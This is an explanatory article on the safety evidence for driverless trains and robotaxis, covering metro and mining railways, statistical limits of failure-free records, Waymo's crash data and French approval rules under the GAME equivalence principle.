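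The participants disagreed about safety. Drivers tended to regard the line as safe if everyone did their job, while some of the administrative staff saw safety as a goal that is never fully reached. One pointed out that closing a railway can add to the danger, because passengers may drive instead. Another example came from Stonehaven in Scotland, where a train derailed in 2020 on debris that heavy rain had washed onto the track from a defective drain. A better drain would have prevented the derailment, whereas a driver or sensor with better vision would probably still have seen the debris too late. Eight people cannot represent an industry, and the researchers recruited them through ASLEF, the train drivers' union, which has an obvious interest in keeping drivers. Their point about route knowledge still holds, though a digital map can supply part of that knowledge.

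### What runs in 2026

The largest driverless railway outside the metros belongs to the mining company Rio Tinto. Its AutoHaul system carries iron ore from the Pilbara region of Western Australia to the coast on about 1,700 km of company track. The first delivery, in July 2018, carried about 28,000 tonnes of ore over 280 km. The trains are 2.4 km long, and controllers supervise them from Perth, about 1,500 km away.

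Rio Tinto's AutoHaul trains run through public level crossings, where the company installed cameras and better warning equipment. The locomotives have cameras too, but a loaded train can need more than a kilometre to stop, so a controller who saw a lorry on a crossing could seldom prevent a collision. AutoHaul is essentially a metro's control system on a railway that very few people go near. It shows that driverless trains can run without a continuous fence if the surroundings are empty enough, but it is weak evidence that they could do so in a suburb. In May 2024 an AutoHaul train ran into stationary wagons near Karratha, though nobody was hurt.

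For passenger trains, the most advanced German work is the AutomatedTrain project, which ran from July 2023 to September 2026. According to *AutomatedTrain* (2026), a handbook from the national rail digitalisation programme Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a Siemens Mireo train prepared itself for service and ran without a driver from the sidings to the first platform at a test centre. It looked for obstacles on the way and could sound its horn or brake. It compared what it detected with a digital map so that it would not mistake a signal post for an obstacle. At 40 km/h, such a train needs only about 84 metres to stop with the brakes assumed above, well within the range of present sensors. Another train carried Bosch's detection system on the public network in Stuttgart, but only in shadow mode, where the system does not control the train.

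Siemens Mobility's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* quotes a manager's conclusion that fully automated driving in open rail systems "is feasible". That conclusion is fair for slow, empty trains, but the project provides no evidence that it holds for a full train at 160 km/h on a public line. Siemens Mobility and its partners next plan to test obstacle detection on the Berlin S-Bahn in daily operation, with vehicle tests scheduled for 2028.

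The Netherlands tried something similar in 2023. *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein* (Claij, 2026) reports that a train from the manufacturer CAF drove itself a few kilometres from a yard to Groningen station without passengers, and also mentions trials with self-driving freight trains. Russia may be further ahead. *Russia Puts Fully Self-Driving Train on Open City Rails* (Sputnik, 2026) describes a Lastochka train in Moscow with no driver in the cab. However, Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the train could still have had staff elsewhere on board, which would make it GoA3.

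Sensor range is not much of a problem for trams, unlike fast trains. A tram at 50 km/h can stop in about 53 metres if its brakes take a second to act and then slow it at 2.5 metres per second squared. The harder problem is that it shares the street with cyclists, cars and children, and its computer has to predict what they will do, much as a robotaxi's does. When Siemens ran a tram automatically through the streets of Potsdam in 2018, a driver stayed aboard, ready to take over.

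Engineers also still plan for people to help. Naumann describes tests of a tablet that would let staff drive a train remotely, for instance to the next station, if its automation failed. *Automatisierung kann den Betrieb von Vollbahnen ohne menschliche Mitwirkung abwickeln* (Brandenburger, 2022) treats the idea in its title, that automation can run mainline railways without human involvement, as a myth.

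### Technology or money?

In 2016 the head of Deutsche Bahn, Rüdiger Grube, predicted fully automatic trains on parts of the German network by 2021, 2022 or 2023. France's state railway, SNCF, said in 2018 that it would have prototypes of driverless regional and freight trains by 2023. Neither country had driverless mainline trains in regular passenger service by late 2026. A more modest German plan was on time, and in October 2021 Hamburg's S-Bahn presented trains that drove themselves between stations with a driver in the cab. Automatic driving of that kind is still spreading, and Finland had its first run on an ETCS mainline only in March 2026, according to Siemens Mobility's *Siemens Demonstrates the Nordic Region's First Automated Train Drive with ETCS* (2026).

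Some of the delay is technical. AutoHaul's owner, Rio Tinto, was rich, controlled the trains and the track, and would keep all the savings. The system also did not depend on recognising obstacles from the cab. Even so, Rio Tinto planned the first driverless train for 2014 but did not run its first delivery until 2018, and the cost rose from $518 million to about $940 million. Passenger railways also have to solve the problem of recognising obstacles. A review that Tagiew cites found about a tenth as much research on perception for trains as for road vehicles, and no advance in technical maturity for two decades.

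Money matters at least as much, because a train driver's wage is spread over many passengers. If a driver costs €50 an hour and the train carries 300 people, removing the driver saves about 17 cents per passenger per hour, compared with €50 in a taxi with one passenger. A railway could avoid the perception problem by fencing its track and sending its signals by radio, but Tagiew considers this uneconomic on the mainline. Even for metros, where the technology has worked for decades, Flamm (2018), in *Automatisierung Bahn*, calls the cost of converting existing lines extremely high, and McMurray reports a fierce American debate over whether savings on wages justify it.

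Labour shortages may change the economics of driverless trains. Johannes Steiniger, a parliamentary state secretary at Germany's economy ministry, promoted them partly as a way to keep lines running when skilled staff are scarce. Moving empty trains in and out of sidings takes up drivers' time without carrying passengers, and because these movements are slow, they are the obvious place to start automating. They still need a driver in 2026, which suggests that sensor range is not the only obstacle. DLR points to regulatory hurdles for full automation on the mainline.

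Driverless operation seems to make the most economic sense where a railway has to replace its equipment anyway, as Jäger and Meirich (2018) found for metros in *Automatisierung Bahn*. Copenhagen is about to try this approach on its suburban network, the S-bane. Railway News' *Siemens, Stadler Confirm €3B Copenhagen S-Bane GoA4 Train Deal* (2026) reports an order for 226 trains that can run without staff aboard, costing about €3 billion. The S-bane has its own tracks, so it is closer to a metro than most railways are, although the article calls it an open system. The target for full driverless operation is 2033, but deliveries will run from 2032 to 2040, so most of the new trains will probably arrive after that.

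## How much can years of safe running prove?

Years of safe running can show that common accidents have become rarer, but they reveal little about accidents that should happen once in a billion hours. No metro has run long enough to show from its record alone that it meets its safety target, so engineers also rely on the design of the line and its software. Robotaxis drive on unfenced streets, and there is no proof that they recognise what is in front of them, so the case for their safety depends much more on their record. By mid-2026 the largest American fleet had driven far enough to show that it is involved in many fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar streets, but not far enough to compare deaths.

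### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose that a system fails dangerously at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). An assessor who has seen n clean hours can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 3/n

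because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as three failures in 1,000 hours.

An operator who wanted to show in this way that a system fails at most once in a billion hours, the stricter end of SIL 4, would need three billion hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 6,000 hours a year, would take 500 years to accumulate those hours. If one dangerous failure occurred, the fleet would need about 790 years in total.

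Even a generous estimate of the hours driverless metros have run is too low to demonstrate SIL 4. If 1,000 unattended trains had been in service since Lille opened in 1983, they would have run for about 260 million hours by now. If none had failed dangerously, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures would be about 1.2 in 100 million hours, slightly above the highest rate SIL 4 allows. The real trains came from several makers with different designs, and one of them did fail, in Yokohama.

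Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made this argument about software in general. They had in mind requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Their example was the airliner, whose test flights before certification are so short that they add almost nothing to the assessor's existing confidence. Also in 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued that testers need more testing than anyone can carry out, whether they treat a program as a sealed box or model its internal structure.

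A failure-free record also looks like a weak basis for forecasting. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is n/(n + t). A system that has run for a million hours without failing then has only an even chance of getting through the next million.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. A supplier's claim of SIL 4 for train protection therefore rests mainly on proofs, reviews and redundant equipment. Forty years of service have some value because they could have exposed a gross mistake in that reasoning, but they could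 not have replaced it.

### When a record transfers

The calculation also assumes that nothing important changes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini, 2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls this "invariance in a system and the way it is used". The assumption has four parts, and the table applies each to a metro line that keeps running and to the step from metros to cars.

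| Condition | A metro line, from one year to the next | From metros to robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Same system | Yes, until new trains or equipment arrive | No: written rules in one, learned perception in the other |
| Same use | Same route, nearly the same timetable | No: the car also steers, and its route varies |
| Same surroundings | Same closed track | No: open streets |
| No significant change | Long periods with the same software | No: developers keep changing the software |

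The step from metros to cars fails on all four, so no number of metro hours can go into the formula for a car. A metro's record does not always transfer even to another metro. Yokohama's older trains had no motor controller that stored a direction, so their years of service revealed nothing about the fault in the newer ones.

Strigini agrees that the conditions rarely hold exactly. He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails when all the evidence counts in full must be even weaker when some of it counts for less. He also sees a difficulty in reasoning from a whole class of machines. American regulators know that most types of large airliner have turned out to be safe, but at certification they must decide whether a new type will be one of the rare exceptions.

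Some driverless cars perform very poorly. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track in Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Autoware.Universe is software that anyone can download, so its results are no evidence about a commercial robotaxi. By the same reasoning, one company's good record is no evidence that another company's robotaxis are safe.

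### What earlier evidence can add

Before developers put an autonomous car on the road, they test it in simulation, on tracks and with a human at the wheel. Strigini's group has worked out how an assessor can combine the results with evidence from the miles it then drives. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method fills in the rest with the assumptions least favourable to the car.

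A simplified example shows how it works. Suppose the aim is to be 95% confident that a car has at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Before it drives on public roads, its engineers are 90% confident that it is ten times better than that, with at most one per billion. They can say nothing about the remaining 10%. The worst case is that the good 90% only just meets the stricter goal, and that the other 10% lies just above the limit, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. After n miles without a fatal crash, the assessor's confidence is

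0.9·e^(−n/10⁹) / (0.9·e^(−n/10⁹) + 0.1·e^(−n/10⁸))

and it reaches 95% after 83 million miles. The answer depends heavily on the starting point:

| Confidence before driving that the car meets the stricter goal | Miles without a fatal crash needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 571 million |
| 50% | 327 million |
| 90% | 83 million |
| 95% | none |

The simple formula, which ignores all earlier evidence, gives 300 million miles. An assessor with strong earlier evidence can therefore skip most of that driving, but one who treats weak evidence cautiously needs at least that much. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) similarly concludes that prior knowledge helps a great deal if the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. If a fatal crash happened just as the assessor with the 90% starting point reached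 95%, that confidence would fall to 66% or less.

A proof like the one for Paris line 14 can justify starting confidence in train protection, because it rules out whole classes of error before the first journey. Developers of learned perception have no equivalent proof, so they have to justify their starting confidence with test results. The metro record could also raise that confidence, but only if driverless cars shared the features that made metros safe, and cars lack most of them.

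Later work deals with fleets that grow and change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer claims safety only for a short period ahead and expands as safe miles accumulate. Under the forecasting formula, even an assessor who started from ignorance can be 91% confident of another million safe miles after the first ten million, but not of another hundred million. Other researchers have studied when miles driven before a software change may still count after it. Counting them requires an argument that the change is an improvement.

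Salako and Muhammad also show that when a log doesn't distinguish between types of error, even a deliberately cautious reading of it can produce dangerously optimistic claims. In their example, a safety monitor in a car makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, twice intervening needlessly and twice missing a danger. If the log records only that there were four errors, an assessor doesn't know how many were missed dangers.

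### 275 million miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the zero-failure calculation to cars. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least that safe, a developer would need

2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take far longer, because it requires about 96 deaths, and at the human rate those would occur over 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of testing. Injuries are much more common, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to match human drivers on that measure. The most experienced developer had then driven about 1.3 million.

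Derek Jones, a software researcher on the same mailing list as Strigini, called the 400-year figure "just silly". He asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether test drives could justify letting such cars onto the roads in large numbers. Jones's fleet could exist only after somebody had decided that the cars were safe enough.

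In practice, American states let companies operate driverless cars on a small scale before there was much evidence about their safety. The evidence accumulated as the fleets grew.

### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That nearly matches Kalra and Paddock's figure, but it does not meet their test, which allows no deaths, whoever is to blame. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

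There are now plenty of data on less severe harm. Waymo publishes the number of crashes involving its cars, regardless of fault, and an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The first three rows of the table cover all types of crash and use totals calculated from Waymo's published differences. Each of the other rows counts only injury crashes of one type. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's crash counts using the usual Poisson method, treating the human estimate as exact.

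| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99) |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98) |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58) |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97) |
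| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94) |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92) |

Chance can't explain reductions of this size, but some of the individual figures are less certain than they look. The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on three crashes, and Waymo leaves out cases for which it doesn't yet have a police report. Waymo also lists a 100% reduction in serious injuries for Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about two such crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none.

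Rear-end crashes have fallen least, probably because a car can avoid hitting others more easily than it can avoid being hit. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared federal crash reports from all American operators with a national sample of human crashes from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers rear-end others exactly as often as they are rear-ended. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. They could also produce this pattern by braking suddenly for harmless objects, causing drivers behind to hit them. One sign of this would be an excess of driverless cars standing still when hit from behind, but Jang looked for one and found none.

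The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed reports of 977 incidents involving Level 4 cars. Companies have to report even trivial scrapes, whereas people often don't report real crashes, so the researchers judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, with an interval from 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

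Waymo's own researchers also found 85% fewer serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Their study with the insurer Swiss Re, which Waymo describes as still under peer review, used liability claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

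None of this shows whether the cars cause fewer deaths. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on roads other than motorways. At that rate, Waymo's first 50 million miles would include 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and none about a third of the time, so the absence of deaths over that distance is almost no evidence of a lower death rate. Over 271 million miles, the same rate would produce about six fatal crashes on average, and two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison of deaths and does not report them separately. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but the injury figures would not reveal a rare kind of failure that kills without first causing many lesser injuries.

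### Is the comparison fair?

The human average includes people who drive drunk, texting or half asleep. Streetsblog (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low" in its headline on the IIHS study, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average does not by itself make a car safe. A stricter benchmark would shrink Waymo's advantage but not remove it. If such bad driving accounted for half of all human injury crashes, sober and attentive drivers would have about 1.9 per million miles, and Waymo's 0.67 would still be 64% lower. The Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with human drivers in recent car models that have modern safety aids, and the reductions barely changed, at 86% and 90%.

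The choice of human drivers for comparison matters more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues do neither, and average over the whole urban area, including Oakland. Comparing Waymo's rate of 0.67 with their figure would reduce its advantage in the city from 90% to 47%. That would be too harsh, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that never reached the police. Reasonable researchers differ on these choices, which affect the exact percentage in Waymo's table but not the direction of the result.

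Much of the information comes from the company under examination. Waymo supplies the mileage even for the IIHS study, and operators write the crash reports. Jang had a language model read those reports to determine which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes the recorded damage showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them correctly, apparently because it followed the way the operator described the crash. Operators have also withheld facts. After one of Cruise's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in 2023, California regulators fined the company and concluded that it had been less than truthful, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). Waymo would find it harder to hide enough serious crashes to explain its results, because other drivers, hospitals, police and insurers also know about them. It also publishes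 the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

Empty cars also distort the comparison. Nobody was aboard in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes injure someone. But airbag deployments fell just as much as injury crashes did, and empty cars can't explain that fall, because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

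Critics also object that the roads are easy. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The published comparison excludes motorway driving for both Waymo and human drivers, and the cities get hardly any snow. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo answers that it compares its cars with people driving in the same parts of the same cities. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result still applies only to streets like these.

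The fourth condition for using a record, that nothing significant changes, is the hardest for Waymo to meet. Its total mileage combines several generations of cars and many software releases since 2020. If each release counted as a new system, none would have driven far enough to prove much. Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, and that it checks every release against its own criteria before deploying it. Roughly a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so old software does not dominate the average. Still, the record is evidence that a new release is safe only if there is a good argument that the changes did no harm.

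This also weakens a popular comparison between driverless cars and drug trials. A drug stays the same during a trial and patients are assigned to it at random, whereas Waymo keeps changing its software and chooses its streets. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who argues that driverless cars have reached the point at which doctors would stop a trial early, because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. Schneier also quotes an author who argues the opposite, that regulators would halt a drug trial after so many deaths and injuries, but this argument leaves out the comparison group. Patients die in many cancer trials, and the trial's monitors look at whether more die with the drug than without it.

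### The school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses, though no child was hurt. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded at least 19 cases in a few months, and said five of them happened after Waymo had issued an update to correct the problem. In December, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars.

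Waymo's crash statistics were excellent throughout, but they could not have revealed the fault, because they don't count cars that pass a bus without hitting anyone. If one illegal pass in a thousand ended with a child being hit, there would be a 98% chance of nineteen passes occurring without hitting a child. The district found the cases by checking recordings from cameras on the buses.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and a driver who does may never be caught. But their mistakes are mostly separate, whereas every car in a fleet runs the same software and can repeat the same mistake wherever the same situation arises. A metro line carries a similar risk, since the trains in Yokohama shared one design for their direction wires. A successful correction to a fleet's shared software also reaches every car at once. An assessor therefore needs both a good average and a search for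 particular situations the system handles badly, including those that haven't yet caused an injury because they are rare or because of luck.

### Other operators

Almost all of this evidence concerns Waymo. The company was involved in 455 of the 456 driverless crashes in Jang's sample for 2021 to 2024, counting a crash as driverless only if its report lists no operator of any kind. Other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage, so researchers can compare the kinds of crashes the companies' vehicles have but not how often they crash.

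Cruise, now closed, is the best-documented alternative to Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes of its driverless cars that a reasonable person might have reported. They judged that the car was or may have been the main cause in 22% of them, compared with 16% for Waymo. With such small numbers, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the two fleets drove in different places. For Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, they found only ten reportable crashes, including those with a safety driver aboard.

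Jang's comparison of crash types covers every operator. Single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, between a fifth and just over half as large depending on how one counts. The share that involve turning across another vehicle's path is less than half as large. These are shares of each group's crashes, so a company with a very high crash rate could show the same pattern. Uber's test programme had a worse record than Waymo's. One of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel, and Uber later gave up developing driverless cars.

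### What has stood in for the fence

Waymo's record refutes the strongest version of the claim that machines can be trusted only behind fences. Its cars rely on learned perception, with no complete proof and no barrier around them, yet they have driven among pedestrians and cyclists for years and injured far fewer people than average drivers do. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale."

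That is a lower standard than a metro's. If Waymo's cars average 15 miles per hour, they have driven for about 18 million hours. Even if they had never failed dangerously, by the 3/n rule their true rate of dangerous failure could still be as high as one every six million hours, which is 17 times the looser limit of SIL 4. Driverless cars have not needed to meet that target to improve on human drivers, because human drivers crash so often.

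A metro's fence keeps people out of the train's way. Waymo partly makes up for the lack of one by keeping its cars out of places they are not ready for. It serves areas it has mapped in advance, such as 50 square miles of Nashville, and enlarges them in stages. In a new city, its cars first drive with a specialist at the wheel, then empty or with employees aboard, and only later with the public. In August 2026 it opened its service on Dallas streets to everyone, but it had not yet begun driverless tests on the motorways there. When a car can't interpret something, it can send a request to remote staff, though the staff could not keep up during the San Francisco power cut.

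Waymo built this record under these restrictions, so it becomes weaker evidence whenever the company relaxes them. Waymo plans to open in London, Singapore and Munich, and traffic in the first two drives on the left. Its American miles are a good reason for initial confidence, but local evidence will take much longer to gather for the more serious harms. If human drivers there crashed as often as those in Waymo's American cities, 0.8 million miles without an injury crash would be enough to show that the cars have fewer of them than human drivers. It would take 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show the same for serious injuries, and about 136 million without a fatal crash to show it for deaths.

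## Can AI be approved the way metros are?

Waymo gathered most of its evidence on public streets, whereas a metro builder has to satisfy outside assessors before any passenger boards. This suggests a more modest use of the metro precedent. Other autonomous systems can't cite the metros' safety record as evidence of their own safety, but they could adopt the metros' approval process. France has used a similar process for driverless road vehicles since 2022, with the same safety rule, kind of assessor and agency, though the state no longer makes the final decision. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has rough counterparts for several of the steps, but there is no agreement on which system to compare a new model with or what rate of failure is tolerable.

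### How a driverless line gets approved

Converting Paris line 1 took about ten years from the first proposal. In 2002, RATP's board considered a paper on converting an existing line, according to the trade magazine Rail Engineer. A feasibility study followed in 2003, and the board approved the project in April 2004. The regional transport authority approved it in 2005, according to slides by RATP (2012). These decisions settled whether the project was worth doing. French law has a separate process for deciding whether the line would be safe.

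Engineers start with a hazard analysis. They work through a standard list of accidents, such as collisions, derailments and trains striking people, and identify what could lead to each one. On line 1, removing the driver meant nobody in the cab would see a person on the track. The conversion itself added a hazard, because RATP was not allowed to interrupt the service. Builders worked in three-hour shifts at night, and driverless trains shared the line with driven ones for a time.

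The engineers then set requirements for each hazard. Some of these are tolerable failure rates, such as SIL 4 for train protection. STRMTG, the agency that publishes the French accident counts, considers numerical targets useful for a single function but not enough for a whole metro, where too many factors interact.

The safety case begins with a preliminary file that sets the standards the project must meet, and ends with a final file of evidence that the finished line meets them. An independent assessor with state approval or formal accreditation checks the safety case. On line 1, ClearSy also reread the B models and Ada code of the safety-critical software, in what it calls a "second look". Before the line opens, the operator runs trains without passengers to test the equipment and the staff together. The prefect, who represents the central state locally, then decides, with STRMTG's advice,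 whether the line may open.

A later change reopens the approval process if it alters the safety demonstration. STRMTG's *Attendus des services de l'Etat sur les modifications d'automatisme de conduite* (2025), a presentation to metro and tram operators, describes numerous changes to the automation in Paris, Lyon, Marseille and Lille, many of them made after opening. These changes have disrupted services and can affect safety, so the state wants to follow them more closely.

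### At least as safe as what already runs

*Décret n° 2017-440* (2017) sets the safety rules for French metros and trams. Its central principle is GAME, short for the French for "globally at least equivalent". A new or modified system must be at least as safe overall, for passengers, staff and third parties, as the existing system or as others that provide comparable services. STRMTG had already issued its first guide to the principle in 2006, during the line 1 project.

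The current guide, STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), accepts three kinds of evidence: compliance with recognised standards, comparison with a system already in service, and an explicit analysis of the risks. As an example of the first, its model form marks the detection of obstacles in train doors as "closed" on the basis of compliance with the European door standard. Yet the door tests in Lyon showed that compliant doors can still fail to detect a trapped passenger. Because a standard is limited by the experience behind it, the rule also requires builders to take account of what has happened on similar systems.

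A builder who argues safety by comparison must choose an existing system that has run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. Metros must be compared with metros and trams with trams, and the builder must identify every difference between the old system and the new one. Two such years are weak evidence by themselves. Twenty trains running 6,000 hours a year would accumulate 240,000 hours in that time, and by the 3/n rule a clean record is still compatible with a dangerous failure every 80,000 hours. The comparison is convincing mainly because the older line normally has its own safety case.

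STRMTG also gives builders no credit for the lives a new metro saves by drawing people out of their cars. A metro less safe than others would still save lives this way, so giving credit for them would lower the standard for every later metro. Builders also may not offset a higher risk of collisions, derailments or fires, which can hurt many people at once, with a lower risk of accidents to individuals. Showing that each part is safe is not enough, because danger can come from the combination, as it did in Yokohama.

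The method is harder to transfer without a record, because two of the three kinds of evidence depend on one. Hunter and colleagues asked people who had worked on new British lines how they made sure the lines were safe. They essentially described following guidelines from earlier routes, which the industry updates after incidents. The builder of an entirely new kind of system can copy this procedure but has no such experience to draw on.

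### The same rule on the road

The Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Décret no 2021-873 du 29 juin 2021* (2021) applies the equivalence rule to automated road transport in almost the same words. It adds that the comparison must allow for reasonably foreseeable traffic conditions on the route. The vehicles may run only on predefined routes or in predefined areas, and must detect when they are outside the conditions they were designed for. The rules took effect in September 2022, and France extended them to freight in November 2024, according to CCFA (2026), the French carmakers' association.

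The assessors carried over too. They need STRMTG's approval. They review the design of the vehicles and their equipment, then the plan for a particular route, then the finished service. STRMTG's *Mission de l'organisme qualifié agréé pour l'évaluation de la sécurité* (2025) also requires an assessment of substantial changes. Once the service is running, an assessor audits its safety management every year.

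The state's decision on whether a metro may open did not carry over to automated road vehicles. Under the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Cadre règlementaire national relatif aux conditions d'utilisation des véhicules automatisés* (2022), the organiser of the service decides when it may start, after receiving the assessor's opinion. STRMTG's *The French regulatory framework for automated road transport systems (ARTS)* describes that opinion as advisory and states that the agency is not responsible for examining files or inspecting systems. However, the decree gives the agency access to the files and lets it order extra tests.

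How much this matters depends on who the organiser is. For an ordinary bus route, it is the local transport authority, which has its own reasons to be careful. For services that carry individual customers, which would probably include robotaxis, the decree makes the operator the organiser, and the operator may also have designed the system. A robotaxi company could therefore apparently design a system, run it and decide to open it without anyone else's permission, though it would need an outside opinion. It is unclear how many services have completed the process since 2022, so there is little evidence of how well it works.

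In France, too, an automated road system cannot be approved based on the metros' overall safety record. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) requires it to be compared with another automated road system, again with at least two years in service. An assessor may accept a comparison with a different kind of transport only for components that both share. For some hazards, however, designers can borrow metro rules. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) suggests adapting parts of the driverless metro standard for fires, because neither vehicle has staff aboard to deal with one. These parts cover smoke alarms that alert the control room, emergency handles, and video and voice links. The response to a fire still depends on the surroundings, since a burning bus should normally stop at once and let people out, but not in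 a tunnel.

### One-fifth of the average

A designer who can't cite a comparable road system has to analyse the risks explicitly, and STRMTG provides starting figures for crashes. It takes French crash rates from 2015 to 2019, corrects the injury figures for crashes unrecorded by police, and multiplies all the figures by 0.2. This factor reflects the competent and careful driver that EU rules use as a reference, and the EU's goal of cutting road deaths. The table gives the results as the average distance between crashes.

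| Type of road or service | Fatal crashes, 2015–2019 average | Target for fatal crashes | Target for other injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 529 million km | 2,650 million km | 44 million km |
| National roads | 126 million km | 631 million km | 16 million km |
| Other roads | 158 million km | 792 million km | 14 million km |
| Urban public transport | 35 million km | 176 million km | 9 million km |

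No developer could demonstrate such rates by test driving, so the designer divides the target among the things that can go wrong. The condition is

Σ Tᵢ·Cᵢ ≤ target

where Tᵢ is the rate at which malfunctions create dangerous situation i, and Cᵢ is the chance that the circumstances turn it into a crash. Take a vehicle that averages 20 km/h on the roads in the third row. Its target is one fatal crash in about 40 million hours. Suppose the designer allots a tenth of this to running red lights, or one fatal crash in 400 million hours. If there is crossing traffic 10% of the time, and every such error then kills someone, the vehicle may run a red light once in 40 million hours. In a real analysis, the designer first deducts a share for crashes with other causes, such as a driver who hits the vehicle from behind while it waits. Experts have to estimate that share.

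The designer then splits the permitted rate between two causes. The first is equipment that fails, such as a camera that stops working, for which engineers can use established methods and safety levels like SIL. The second is equipment that works as designed but misreads the scene, which is the typical weakness of learned perception. STRMTG calls the "rate" for this second cause a convenience of language and, instead of calculating it, relies on analysis and tests that become more demanding as the permitted rate falls. The road rules have a tolerable failure rate for the whole system but, as in rail, there is no agreed way to prove that a learned model stays within its share.

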